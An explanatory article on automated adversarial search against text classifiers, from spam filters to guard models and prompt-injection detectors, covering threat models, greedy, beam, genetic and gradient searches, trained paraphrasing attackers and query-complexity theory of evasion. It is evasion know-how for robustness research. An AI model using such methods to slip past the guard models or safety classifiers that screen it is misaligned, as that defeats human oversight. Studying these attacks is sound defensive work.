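# Automated adversarial search against text classifiers and detectors, and what its results establish

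## Text classifiers, detectors and the attacks used to test them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a small number of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, abusive or acceptable, and written by a person or by a machine. Mail providers, social networks, universities and AI companies use classifiers to screen far more text than people could check, and some of the people whose texts are screened want to evade them. Automated adversarial search tests how easily they could do so. A search program alters a text, submits it to the classifier and uses the result to choose the next alteration, repeating this until the classifier misclassifies a version or the search reaches a preset limit. The technique is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks.

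### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most text classifiers work in two steps. They turn the text into a number, the score, and then compare the score with a threshold. The spam filters of the early 2000s are simple enough to show both steps in full. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper of 2005, describe the naive Bayes filter, at that time the most popular kind. Training it amounts to counting how often each word turns up in a collection of spam and in a collection of legitimate mail. The score of a new message is then a sum:

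score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how much of the incoming mail is spam at all. Each later term is the weight of one word, positive if the word is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. (The filter is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each category.)

Suppose a toy filter uses logarithms to base 2 and receives equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, so that the first term is zero. If "prize" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, its weight is +3. If "free" is four times as common and "claim" twice as common, their weights are +2 and +1. A message with all three words scores 6, so a filter with a threshold of 4 blocks it. Modern neural classifiers replace the word counts with millions or billions of learned parameters and account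 for word order, but they too usually produce a score and compare it with a threshold.

A classifier with two categories can go wrong in two ways. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, ran a naive Bayes filter over 10,075 of his own emails and published the percentages, from which these counts follow:

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (3,417) | 3,410 caught | 7 missed |
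| Legitimate mail (6,658) | 4 false alarms | 6,654 delivered correctly |

The detection rate is the share of spam that the filter catches, here 99.80%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate mail that it blocks, here 0.06%.

Moving the threshold lowers one kind of error and raises the other. Suppose the toy filter gives ten spam messages the scores 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and ten legitimate ones −6, −5, −4, −3, −3, −2, 0, 1, 3 and 5. If it blocks everything that scores 4 or more, it misses two spam messages and raises one false alarm. At a threshold of 2, it misses one spam message and raises two false alarms. At 6, it raises no false alarms but misses half the spam. A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Lowd and Meek set both of their filters to the same false-alarm rate, 10%, and compared how much spam each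 missed. Later work on detectors often uses 1%.

When harmful messages are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1% can make most flags false. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a classifier with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 990 harmful messages and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven flags are false. Operators who look for something rare therefore have a strong reason to set the threshold high, but then an attacker has to lower a message's score by less to evade the classifier. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a false-alarm rate of 5% and found their filters easier to evade than at 10%.

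### What the classifiers are for

Spam filters are the oldest of the relevant targets. Abuse filters screen social networks and comment sections for insults, threats and hate speech, and either remove the posts they flag or pass them to a human moderator. Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether an essay, review or news story was written by a person or by a language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece.

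Two newer kinds of classifier protect language models. A prompt-injection detector checks whether the web pages, emails and documents that a model reads contain instructions an outsider has planted to divert the model from its user's task. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs, typically for requests for dangerous help and for answers that supply it.

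Depending on the classifier, a false alarm can mean a lost email, a deleted post, a student wrongly accused of cheating, or an unanswered chemistry question. What a message says and does determines whether it is an insult or a request for dangerous help, but whether an essay is machine-written depends on how it was produced, and a person could in principle have written the same words.

### Evasion and the threat model

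Evasion means changing an input so that a classifier misjudges it, while preserving the content or behavior that determines its correct label. Suppose the toy filter gives "meeting" a weight of −2 and "minutes" a weight of −1. A spammer who adds both words to the free-prize message lowers its score from 6 to 3, below the threshold of 4, and the message still advertises the prize. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Evasion happens after training. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning and is a separate subject.

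Calling a classifier "robust to evasion" means almost nothing without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, deleting the advertisement from a spam message would count as evading the filter. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim of robustness with no threat model is usually either impossible or trivial to falsify. They divide a threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities, much as Biggio and Roli (2017) had done in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. For text classifiers, it helps to split capabilities into access, allowed changes and budget, which makes five parts in all.

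The attacker's goal determines which error they try to cause. A spammer wants the filter to let spam through and gains nothing when it blocks a legitimate message. It also matters whether the attacker needs one particular message to pass or whether any will do.

An attacker's knowledge of the classifier ranges from complete, including its parameters (white-box), to little beyond its purpose (black-box). Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker can infer a good deal about the training data from the classifier's purpose. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not follow.

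Access is what the attacker can do with the running system. Some attackers can submit texts and see the score (score feedback), some see only the final decision (label-only feedback), and some get no response at all. The budget limits how much of this they can do. Its main part is usually the query budget, the number of times a search may query the target, but it can also include computing time.

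The allowed changes are the hardest part to specify for text. Work on images usually sets a numerical limit, so that an altered image x′ counts only if its distance from the original x is at most some small ε. For instance, no pixel may change by more than ε. Words have no such scale, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as difficulties in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that text is discrete and that an altered text has to respect the meaning of the original. Researchers therefore tend to list permitted operations, such as adding words, swapping synonyms or paraphrasing, and to require that the meaning stay the same.

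Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 490,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and let the attacker only add words. Without feedback, an attacker could get half of the currently blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. Being able to send test messages reduced the number of words needed to 30.

The attacker without feedback also had to choose the words well. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already been padding their messages with random words. Frequent English words worked, but mostly in quantities above a thousand. The low figures came from words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam: 112 for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for its rival, a maximum entropy filter, each with the collection of English texts that suited it best. (Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from the filters' word weights;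 they did not count delivered messages.)

Accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to how well a filter resisted attack. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-alarm rate, but its weights were more exploitable. The single feature it weighted most heavily toward legitimate mail could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. However, an attacker who has to guess does not know which feature that is, and naive Bayes was generally easier to defeat by guessing.

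### From spam to language models

Two 1998 papers were the first to apply Bayesian statistics to spam. Paul Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that the more effective of their two filters caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false alarms, which is too many for most people's mail. Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* popularized the method in 2002. His *So Far, So Good* (2003) reported the first spam written specifically to get past such filters. He observed that spammers could do this only by using more good words or fewer bad ones. Neither approach was working yet, and his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

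Research on the problem took shape in 2004, when Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on his own filter, POPFile, at a conference at MIT. The first added random words without feedback, and 0.04% of the altered messages were delivered. The second used feedback on which messages had arrived. He found a small set of words that worked, but only after sending 10,000 messages to one user, and he judged this attack impractical.

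A few months later Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took one short advertisement that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, recognised as spam, and padded it with 10 to 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. SpamBayes used two thresholds to sort mail into spam, unsure and legitimate. With 100 common English words added, it classed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. When Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to its training data, 735 still passed. CRM114 let none through at any length.

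Wittel and Wu's finding is an early example of a bounded result, one that holds only for the target, threat model and search that produced it. The same attack failed completely against one filter and succeeded almost completely against SpamBayes. Even the SpamBayes result calls for caution. Random dictionary words also worked against it when enough were added, contrary to what Graham-Cumming had found with POPFile, and Wittel and Wu could only suggest that differences in training mail or scoring might explain this. Graham-Cumming later reported that critics had objected to the test messages because they carried very little header information, which most such filters rely on heavily.

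The first formal treatment also dates from 2004. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, models filter and spammer as two players in a game. Every change to a message has a cost for the spammer and lowers the filter's score by some amount. The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score under the threshold, provided that this costs less than a delivered message is worth. This limits evasion, since a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. The filter can then be adjusted to account for the spammer's best move, and in the paper's experiments such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. The model assumes that each player has all relevant information about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and asked what an attacker could find out about a filter,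 which began the theory of how many queries an attack needs.

Many researchers came to the subject later, through work on neural networks. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently used gradients to find inputs that evade neural networks. Gradients indicate how a small change in each part of the input changes the score. The work on image recognition drew wide attention, and Biggio and Roli complain that much of what followed rediscovered phenomena already known from spam. Attacks on neural text classifiers came next. Language models have since added new targets. NIST notes that as developers build in technical barriers against misuse, attackers try to circumvent them.

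### What a successful search proves, and what a failed one leaves open

A classifier is robust on a message if it still flags the message after every allowed alteration. One valid counterexample refutes a claim of robustness, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim, because the search covers only some of the alterations. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

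A search usually leaves almost all the allowed versions of a message untried. If each word in a 20-word message has five acceptable synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 million billion. A search that tries a million of them has covered fewer than three in ten billion. Random testing is especially weak against rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. A directed search does much better than chance, so if it finds no failures, that is some evidence of robustness, and the evidence is stronger the better the search suits the target. Proving robustness requires either checking every allowed version or a mathematical argument that covers them all.

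Some searches fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Certain defences distort the gradient, which makes gradient-based searches fail, but the evading inputs still exist and a different method can find them.

An evading input refutes a robustness claim only if it lies within the claim's threat model. If a developer claims robustness only to synonym swaps, a successful paraphrase does not refute the claim, though it shows that the claim is of limited use in practice. Many developers also claim only that attacks succeed on at most a certain share of messages, such as 5%, and a single success does not contradict that.

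A failed search is more informative when the attacks are stronger. A static test runs the classifier on a fixed list of attack inputs collected beforehand, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider withstanding non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited value, because existing attacks were tuned for older defences and may well work badly on a new one even where it is weak. The evidence supports this view, at least for images. NIST cites one group of researchers who circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks designed against them.

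## How an automated search for evading inputs works

How much a failed search proves depends on which texts it could try and how it chose among them. Published attacks differ widely in both respects, so their results are hard to compare. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that makes comparison easier by splitting every attack into four parts, so that researchers can change one part and keep the others the same.

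The goal function determines from the classifier's output whether an attempt has succeeded. Against a spam filter, success might mean any score below the threshold. The transformation generates altered versions of a text, for instance by replacing a word with a thesaurus entry or swapping two neighbouring letters. Constraints discard versions that differ too much from the original. The search method chooses which of the remaining versions to submit to the classifier and which of those to alter further. The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, the set of texts that the search may try.

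Constraints on meaning need a measure that a program can compute. Many attacks use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Attacks usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. An attack might accept a new word only if its similarity to the old one is at least 0.9 and both are the same part of speech. These checks substitute for a human reader's judgement of whether the meaning is preserved.

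One attack in the library targeted a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a neural language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The attack changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor". The classifier rated the first version 99% positive and the second 100% negative.

Morris and colleagues classified 16 published attacks by their components. Eleven used some form of greedy search, which makes the change that looks best at each step. Eight of those used a variant that ranks the words before changing them.

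### One search on a film review

Suppose a toy classifier scores film reviews from 0 to 1 and labels a review positive if it scores 0.50 or more. It gives "A charming film with a clever script" a score of 0.92, and the goal is to get the score below 0.50. The transformation replaces a word with one of a few thesaurus entries. The constraints are that the replacement must be the same part of speech, each word can be changed only once, and "a" and "with" can't be changed.

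The search first finds out which words matter by deleting each of the other four words in turn and submitting what is left. The score is 0.70 without "charming", 0.78 without "clever", 0.90 without "script" and 0.91 without "film", so "charming" comes first.

The thesaurus offers "delightful", "engaging", "disarming" and "charm". The last is a noun, so the constraint removes it before it costs a query. The other three score 0.94, 0.81 and 0.63, and the search keeps "disarming". It then tries "smart", "ingenious" and "crafty" in place of "clever", which give 0.60, 0.57 and 0.44. The last score is below the threshold, and the search returns "A disarming film with a crafty script" after 11 queries, including one for the original. (A reader may well find "crafty" a weaker compliment than "clever". The constraints in this example cannot tell.)

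This method is greedy search with word importance ranking. TextFooler, a 2019 attack that later studies often use for comparison, works this way.

### The size of the search space

A text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). The earlier 20-word message, with five synonyms per word, has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A program that tested a thousand texts a second would need about 116,000 years to test them all.

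A greedy search of the same text uses 20 queries to rank the words and at most 100 more to try five substitutes for each. At the same speed, 120 queries take about an eighth of a second. But the search tests only about one in 37 trillion of the possible substituted versions.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination of changes is NP-hard, even for some mathematically simple classifiers. No known method stays fast on every case as texts get longer. Every search of a large space therefore takes shortcuts, and each kind of shortcut misses different texts.

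### Where greedy search fails

Greedy search accepts or rejects each change based on its immediate effect. Suppose a toy filter flags texts that score 0.50 or more, and one text scores 0.80. Replacing word A raises the score to 0.85 and replacing word B raises it to 0.82, but replacing both lowers it to 0.30. A search that accepts only changes that lower the score tries each replacement separately, rejects both, and reports that it found no attack, although replacing both words would evade the filter.

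The naive Bayes spam filter adds up the weights of separate words, so two changes together have exactly the sum of their separate effects. With classifiers that respond to combinations of words, as neural classifiers do, the combined effect can differ from that sum.

Lei and colleagues identified a condition under which greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable score for the attacker's preferred category. Let f(S) be the highest such score the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The condition, called submodularity, is that f has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a word to S never raises f by more than adding the same word to a subset of S would.

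The toy filter violates the condition. The attacker wants the filter to classify the text as "not flagged", and the score for that category starts at 0.20. Permission to change only A adds nothing, because changing A alone would lower the score. If the attacker may already change B, permission to change A as well adds 0.50. Returns therefore increase, so the guarantee does not apply.

Lei and colleagues proved that the condition holds for two kinds of neural text classifier, but only in simplified versions. One is a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number. Even where the guarantee applies, the search may not get the text past the filter. If the best set of changes would bring the "not flagged" score to 0.60, the search is guaranteed to reach only 0.38, and the filter would still flag the text at that score.

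The version of greedy search that Yoo and colleagues tested makes the best available change in each round, even if that change moves the score in the wrong direction. In the toy case, it would accept B at 0.82, add A in the next round and succeed. Each round, it retests every substitute for every unchanged word, so it can take up to 1,050 queries on the 20-word text, compared with 120 for the ranked pass.

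Accepting a worse score does not always help. Suppose the rules allow only two changes, and a third option, C, lowers the score in the toy example from 0.80 to 0.70, but adding A or B to C brings it no lower than 0.65. Greedy search picks C first and ends at 0.65, so the input is still flagged.

### Keeping several candidates

Beam search keeps several texts in each round, and the number it keeps is called the beam width. Greedy search is beam search with a width of one. With a width of two, a search on the toy filter keeps the text with C (0.70) and the text with B (0.82), extends both, and finds the combination of A and B at 0.30.

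A wider beam needs more queries. On the 20-word text, a beam of width eight may need up to 7,700, and it can still lose the path to an evading input. The text has 100 one-word variants, and if eight of them score below 0.82, the text with B drops out of the beam.

Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts and combines them. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a typical cycle. The program scores every text and picks parents, favouring those closest to misclassification. It builds each new text by copying word replacements at random from two parents, then mutates it by making one more replacement at a random position. The new texts replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats.

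Combining texts can find pairs of replacements that greedy search misses. If one parent contains the change to A and the other the change to B, and each replacement has an even chance of being copied, one child in four has both before mutation. But both parents score worse than the original, so selection may remove them before they are combined. Results also vary from run to run because the search involves chance, and it needs many queries. A genetic search with 60 texts and 20 generations needs about 6,000 when each mutation tries five substitutes. Particle swarm optimisation, a related method, moves each text toward its own best earlier version and toward the best version found so far in the whole population.

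A search can also combine methods. In *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) first used a greedy search to find word replacements that fooled the classifier. They then restored the original words one at a time, using a genetic search over the remaining positions to keep the text misclassified. On long film reviews from the website IMDB, their program took 98 seconds per text, compared with 2,477 for an ordinary genetic search and 1,495 for particle swarm. It changed only 2.3% of the words, while three greedy attacks changed between 5.1% and 8.7%. Even a small edit can still change the meaning. In one example, the only edit to a favourable review turned "a good film" into "a harmless film".

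### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can estimate the effect of a change without submitting it. The gradient gives the slope of the score in each direction of the embedding, and the estimated effect of replacing a word is

change in score ≈ gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the gradient at a word is (0.3, −0.2) and a substitute would shift the embedding by (−1, 0.5), the estimated change is −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. One calculation of the gradient yields such an estimate for every substitute of every word, where a search by trial would need 100 queries on the 20-word text.

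The estimate is reliable only for small shifts. Words are discrete, so a substitution can't be made arbitrarily small, and Lei and colleagues note that even synonyms can be far apart in the embedding. A text with an estimated score of 0.40 may actually score 0.78. The estimate for several changes is also the sum of the estimates for each change, so it cannot capture interactions like the one between A and B. Lei and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to select promising words, then tested combinations of substitutes for those words on the classifier itself.

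### Changing only the search method

Published attacks can differ widely in how well they work against the same classifier. Morris and colleagues tested five attacks on an early LSTM classifier, a kind of neural network that reads a text word by word. It classified 77.3% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly, but its accuracy under the attacks ranged from 64.6% down to 2.2%. The attacks differed in their transformations and constraints as well as their search methods, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one of the three.

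Yoo and colleagues found this confusion throughout the literature. New search methods often came with new transformations or looser constraints, and their developers compared the combination with older attacks. To separate the effects, Yoo and colleagues ran six search algorithms on the same BERT and LSTM classifiers, in three fixed search spaces. The table gives their results for BERT with substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by units of meaning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test items on which an attack succeeds, and the query counts are averages per successful attack.

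| Search method | Short film reviews: ASR | Queries | Yelp reviews: ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 48.8% | 49 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 53.6% | 59 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, all words retested each round | 78.6% | 214 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 81.2% | 632 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic search | 80.0% | 1,670 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
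| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

More thorough searches generally succeeded more often, but with steeply diminishing returns. Across all 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and search space, widening the beam from one (greedy search) to eight raised the success rate by between 0.2 and 6.4 percentage points. Greedy search therefore missed some evading inputs that a wider beam found, but this was uncommon in these tests. Yoo and colleagues suggest that for BERT-like models the search problem may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search does so well. In 12 of the 15 combinations, ranking words by deleting or masking each one worked at least as well as ranking them by the gradient, and it required no access to the classifier's parameters.

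Genetic search used more queries than the beam of width eight in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. This may be partly because Yoo and colleagues ran it with a population of 60. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) reports a modified genetic search with a population of about five, which cut the average number of queries on IMDB reviews from 6,493 to 212 and fooled the classifier more often. Large populations are also a disadvantage under a strict query limit. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), Li, Xu and colleagues tried genetic and particle swarm attacks before settling on a benchmark for defences, and found that both performed poorly under its limit.

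The search space mattered more than the search method. On short film reviews, greedy search with retesting fooled BERT on 78.6% of texts when the substitute words came from HowNet, but on only 20.6% when they came from a set of word embeddings with a minimum similarity of 0.9. In that stricter space, all the methods fooled BERT on between 17.0% and 21.8% of texts.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to a shortage of substitutes. At a similarity of 0.9, the average word in those embeddings has only 0.72 substitutes, and further constraints remove some of these, so a sophisticated search has almost nothing to choose from. A program that repeatedly sampled substitutes at random and kept those that helped succeeded on 17.3% of the film reviews, with about 15 queries each. When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, this program reached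 98.7% with about 16 queries, and greedy search reached 100% with 1,112.

Those last two figures make random choice look better than it is. The random program changed 37.5% of the words, while greedy search changed 9.2%. The random program could also change the same word repeatedly, which the other methods could not. Still, the result undermines any claim that a high success rate shows that a search is clever. Berger and colleagues concluded that the standard tests could not tell search methods apart because they were too strict with their constraints and too easy without them.

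Attacks still differ in ways that make their search methods hard to compare. The genetic search that Singh and colleagues published in June 2026 cut the accuracy of a small neural classifier on film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, a greedy attack from 2020, cut it to 27.6%. But the genetic search had no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning. It also changed more of the words (21% versus 13%) and used more queries (92 versus 59). Any of these differences could account for some of the gain.

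Comparing searches also leaves out the evading texts that all of them miss. When a text has few enough allowed versions, a program can check every one. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) give the example of a short sentence that has 2,951 versions if up to three characters may change to a neighbouring key on the keyboard. They trained classifiers on the errors found by HotFlip, a gradient-guided search, and report that this training seemed to give weak protection once they checked every version.

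### From replacing words to rewriting sentences

Nearly all of these experiments date from a period, beginning around 2018, when attacks on neural text classifiers mainly replaced words or characters one at a time. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) still described the vast majority of attacks this way in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. The experiments' lasting contribution is their methods. Their targets were mostly small classifiers of film reviews, product reviews and news, and the results are a poor guide to how today's larger systems would perform.

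Word replacement also cannot produce most rewordings, such as those that turn an active sentence into a question, merge two clauses or change the style of a passage. A language model can make all of these changes in one step, and Roth and colleagues trained one for this purpose. They started with a paraphrasing model and improved it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was the drop in the target classifier's confidence in the correct label, scaled and capped, and it fell to zero if the paraphrase broke a constraint. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

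After training, the model wrote 48 paraphrases of each new text, and the attack counted as successful if at least one fooled the classifier and met the constraints. Roth and colleagues ran word-replacement attacks under the same constraints. On short film reviews, the rewriter succeeded on 85.5% of texts with 48 queries each. TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% with an average of 52 queries, and the word-replacement attack that used the most queries succeeded on 93.9% with 976. The untrained paraphraser, generating text in the same way, succeeded on only 14.5%, so most of the gain came from training against the target.

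That comparison favors the rewriter in two ways. The 48 queries exclude those used in training, which would outnumber the queries saved if an attacker had only a few texts to disguise. The 85.5% also comes from the best training run, and results varied widely between runs with different random starting points. The paper's text gives 61.9% for what appears to be the same setting, which would put the rewriter behind TextFooler. A separate test on a question classifier provides firmer evidence, because Roth and colleagues averaged three runs. In that test, the rewriter reached 95.8% with 48 queries, while the word-replacement attack that used the most queries reached 91.2% with 150.

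A word-replacement search starts afresh on every text, while a trained rewriter takes most of its effort to train and can then produce many evading versions with little more. On average, about 20 of its 48 versions of each film review succeeded.

Any search can exploit gaps in its constraints, but one that can write whole sentences has many more to find. During training, the model padded sentences with repeated "and"s, inserted phone numbers, cut sentences short and contradicted the original. It also learned to soften reviews by adding "however" or "nonetheless", and Roth and colleagues had to write a new constraint to stop it. When people checked a sample of its successes on financial news, they judged that only 59% had kept their original label, compared with 50% for the rival word-replacement attack.

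An attacker can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model for new versions. This requires no access to the target's parameters, but the results tend to resemble one another. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on a classifier of toxic online comments. Word-level changes failed to evade the classifier, and prompted language models succeeded more often. To test whether the attacks exposed new weaknesses, the paper also counted successes that involved a type of harm absent from the earlier examples. The best prompting method produced one only 5% of the time.

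## How feedback and query limits affect the search

The search on the film review relied on the score returned after each query. If the classifier had returned only "positive" or "negative", 10 of the 11 queries would have come back "positive", including all four deletions, so the search could not have determined that "charming" mattered more than "film". It would have had to try combinations of substitutes in arbitrary order. Three substitutes for each of the four words give 255 altered versions, and in the worst case the search would have tested them all before reaching "A disarming film with a crafty script". Hiding the score makes that version harder to find but doesn't stop the classifier from misclassifying it.

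### Four levels of access

| Access | What the attacker learns from an attempt | What mainly limits the search |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | The score, and from the gradient an estimate for every possible substitution | Computing time |
| Score feedback | One number | Query budget |
| Label-only feedback | One of two answers | Query budget |
| No feedback, with a substitute model | Nothing about the target, everything about the substitute | How many mistakes the two models share |

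An attacker with full knowledge of a classifier can run a copy on their own computers, so no query limit applies. The operator sees nothing until the attacker submits the finished text.

A score gives an attacker more information than a label. A score with three decimals can take about a thousand values and a label only two, so an attacker needs at least ten labels to distinguish as many cases as one score can. In practice the attacker needs more, because most labels are predictable. For example, a text that scores far above the threshold stays flagged whichever word the attacker changes. Labels become informative near the threshold, where a small change can flip them. In a label-only search, it therefore helps to start from a heavily altered text that already passes and undo changes as long as it still passes.

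An attacker with no feedback can train or download a substitute model, use full access to it to search for inputs that fool it, and send only the result to the target. The attack transfers if the target makes the same mistake. Spammers used a crude version of this when they padded messages with common English words, relying on their general knowledge of English in place of a substitute model. Graham-Cumming describes a proposed countermeasure in which the filter ignores common words because an outsider could easily guess them.

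### The cheapest evading input

In their theoretical paper of 2005, Lowd and Meek studied how many label-only queries an attacker needs. Their attacker wants to get past the filter with a message as close as possible to an ideal one, such as the advertisement that sells best. The cost of an altered message x is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the ideal message, xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered one (for instance, 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent), and aᵢ is the price of changing that feature by one unit. Deleting the product's name would hurt a spammer more than deleting most other words, so it has a higher price. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all the messages that the filter lets through, and a message with that cost is a cheapest evading input. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers.

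In a linear classifier, such as naive Bayes, the score is a weighted sum of the features. When the features can take any numerical value, the attacker never needs to change more than one. Suppose the score has to fall by 6 and the attacker wants the smallest total penalty for changing features. One unit of feature A lowers the score by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, and one unit of feature B lowers it by 4 and adds a penalty of 2. Using A alone gives a total penalty of 2, using B alone gives 3, and any mixture gives something in between. The attacker only has to find the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty per unit.

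An attacker who sees only a linear classifier's labels, not its scores, can still estimate its weights. The attacker starts with a blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match a delivered message until the label flips, then narrows the last change to get very close to the threshold. From there, they use binary search to measure how far each other feature has to move to flip the label. A feature that flips it after a small move has a large weight. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can use these estimates to find a message that gets through, with a total change within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, for any ε above zero. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. Hiding the scores therefore delays the attacker but does not keep the weights secret.

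Reconstruction is harder when each feature is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect the label is then NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight flips the label only if some combination of other words brings the score very close to the threshold, and no known method finds such combinations quickly in every case. But a spammer can evade the classifier without this information. If all changes count equally, a simple procedure finds an evading message that uses fewer than twice the minimum number of changes.

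For example, the toy spam filter blocks messages that score 4 or more, and the free-prize message scores 6. Suppose the spammer will only add words and already has a version that passes with a score of 1, after adding "meeting" (−2), "minutes" (−1), "agenda" (−1) and "regards" (−1). The spammer removes one added word at a time and resubmits the message. It still passes without "regards", at 2, and without "agenda" as well, at 3. Removing either "meeting" or "minutes" then gets it blocked, so both stay.

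Next, the spammer tries to replace the pair with a single word and finds that "invoice" (−3) is enough. In general, the procedure stops when the spammer can neither drop a word nor replace two with one. Any two of the added words then lower the score by more than any single unused word would. No list half as long could therefore get the message through, although the spammer has learned hardly anything about the weights.

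Lowd and Meek tested the method on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters with more than 250,000 features. They report that a reduced word list worked almost as well for the attacker and that the number of queries was reasonable, although they suggest sending the queries in parallel.

### Evading a classifier without reconstructing it

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear classifiers to convex-inducing ones, for which either the flagged inputs or the passed inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convex-inducing classifiers include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere.

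Suppose the flagged set is convex, inputs have two features, and the attacker wants to evade the classifier with the smallest total change to an ideal input, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the two features. The inputs with a total change of at most C form a diamond around the ideal input. At each of its four corners, one feature has changed by C and the other has not changed. If the classifier flags all four corners, it must flag the whole diamond because the flagged set is convex, so evasion requires a total change of more than C. If it passes a corner, the attacker has an evading input with a total change of C. Either result gives the attacker a better bound on the minimum change, and the attacker can repeat the test with a new C.

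There are twice as many corners as features. If an input has 100 features and the attacker knows that the minimum cost lies between 1 and 1,000, seven rounds, or at most 1,400 queries, are enough to get within 10% of it. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee that precision in this example with fewer than 100 queries.

When the passing set is convex, checking the diamond's corners is no longer enough, because the diamond can touch the passing set along an edge. Nelson and colleagues gave a randomised method for this case, in which the number of queries per round grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. This growth is polynomial, but D⁵ is ten billion for 100 features.

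The number of queries needed to reconstruct a convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) explains why evasion takes far fewer. Any series of queries leaves many candidate classifiers that would have given the same answers. An attacker who wants to reconstruct the target has to eliminate nearly all the candidates that differ from it, but one who wants to evade it needs only a single input that passes every remaining candidate with close to the minimum change each requires. The remaining candidates may disagree about almost everything else.

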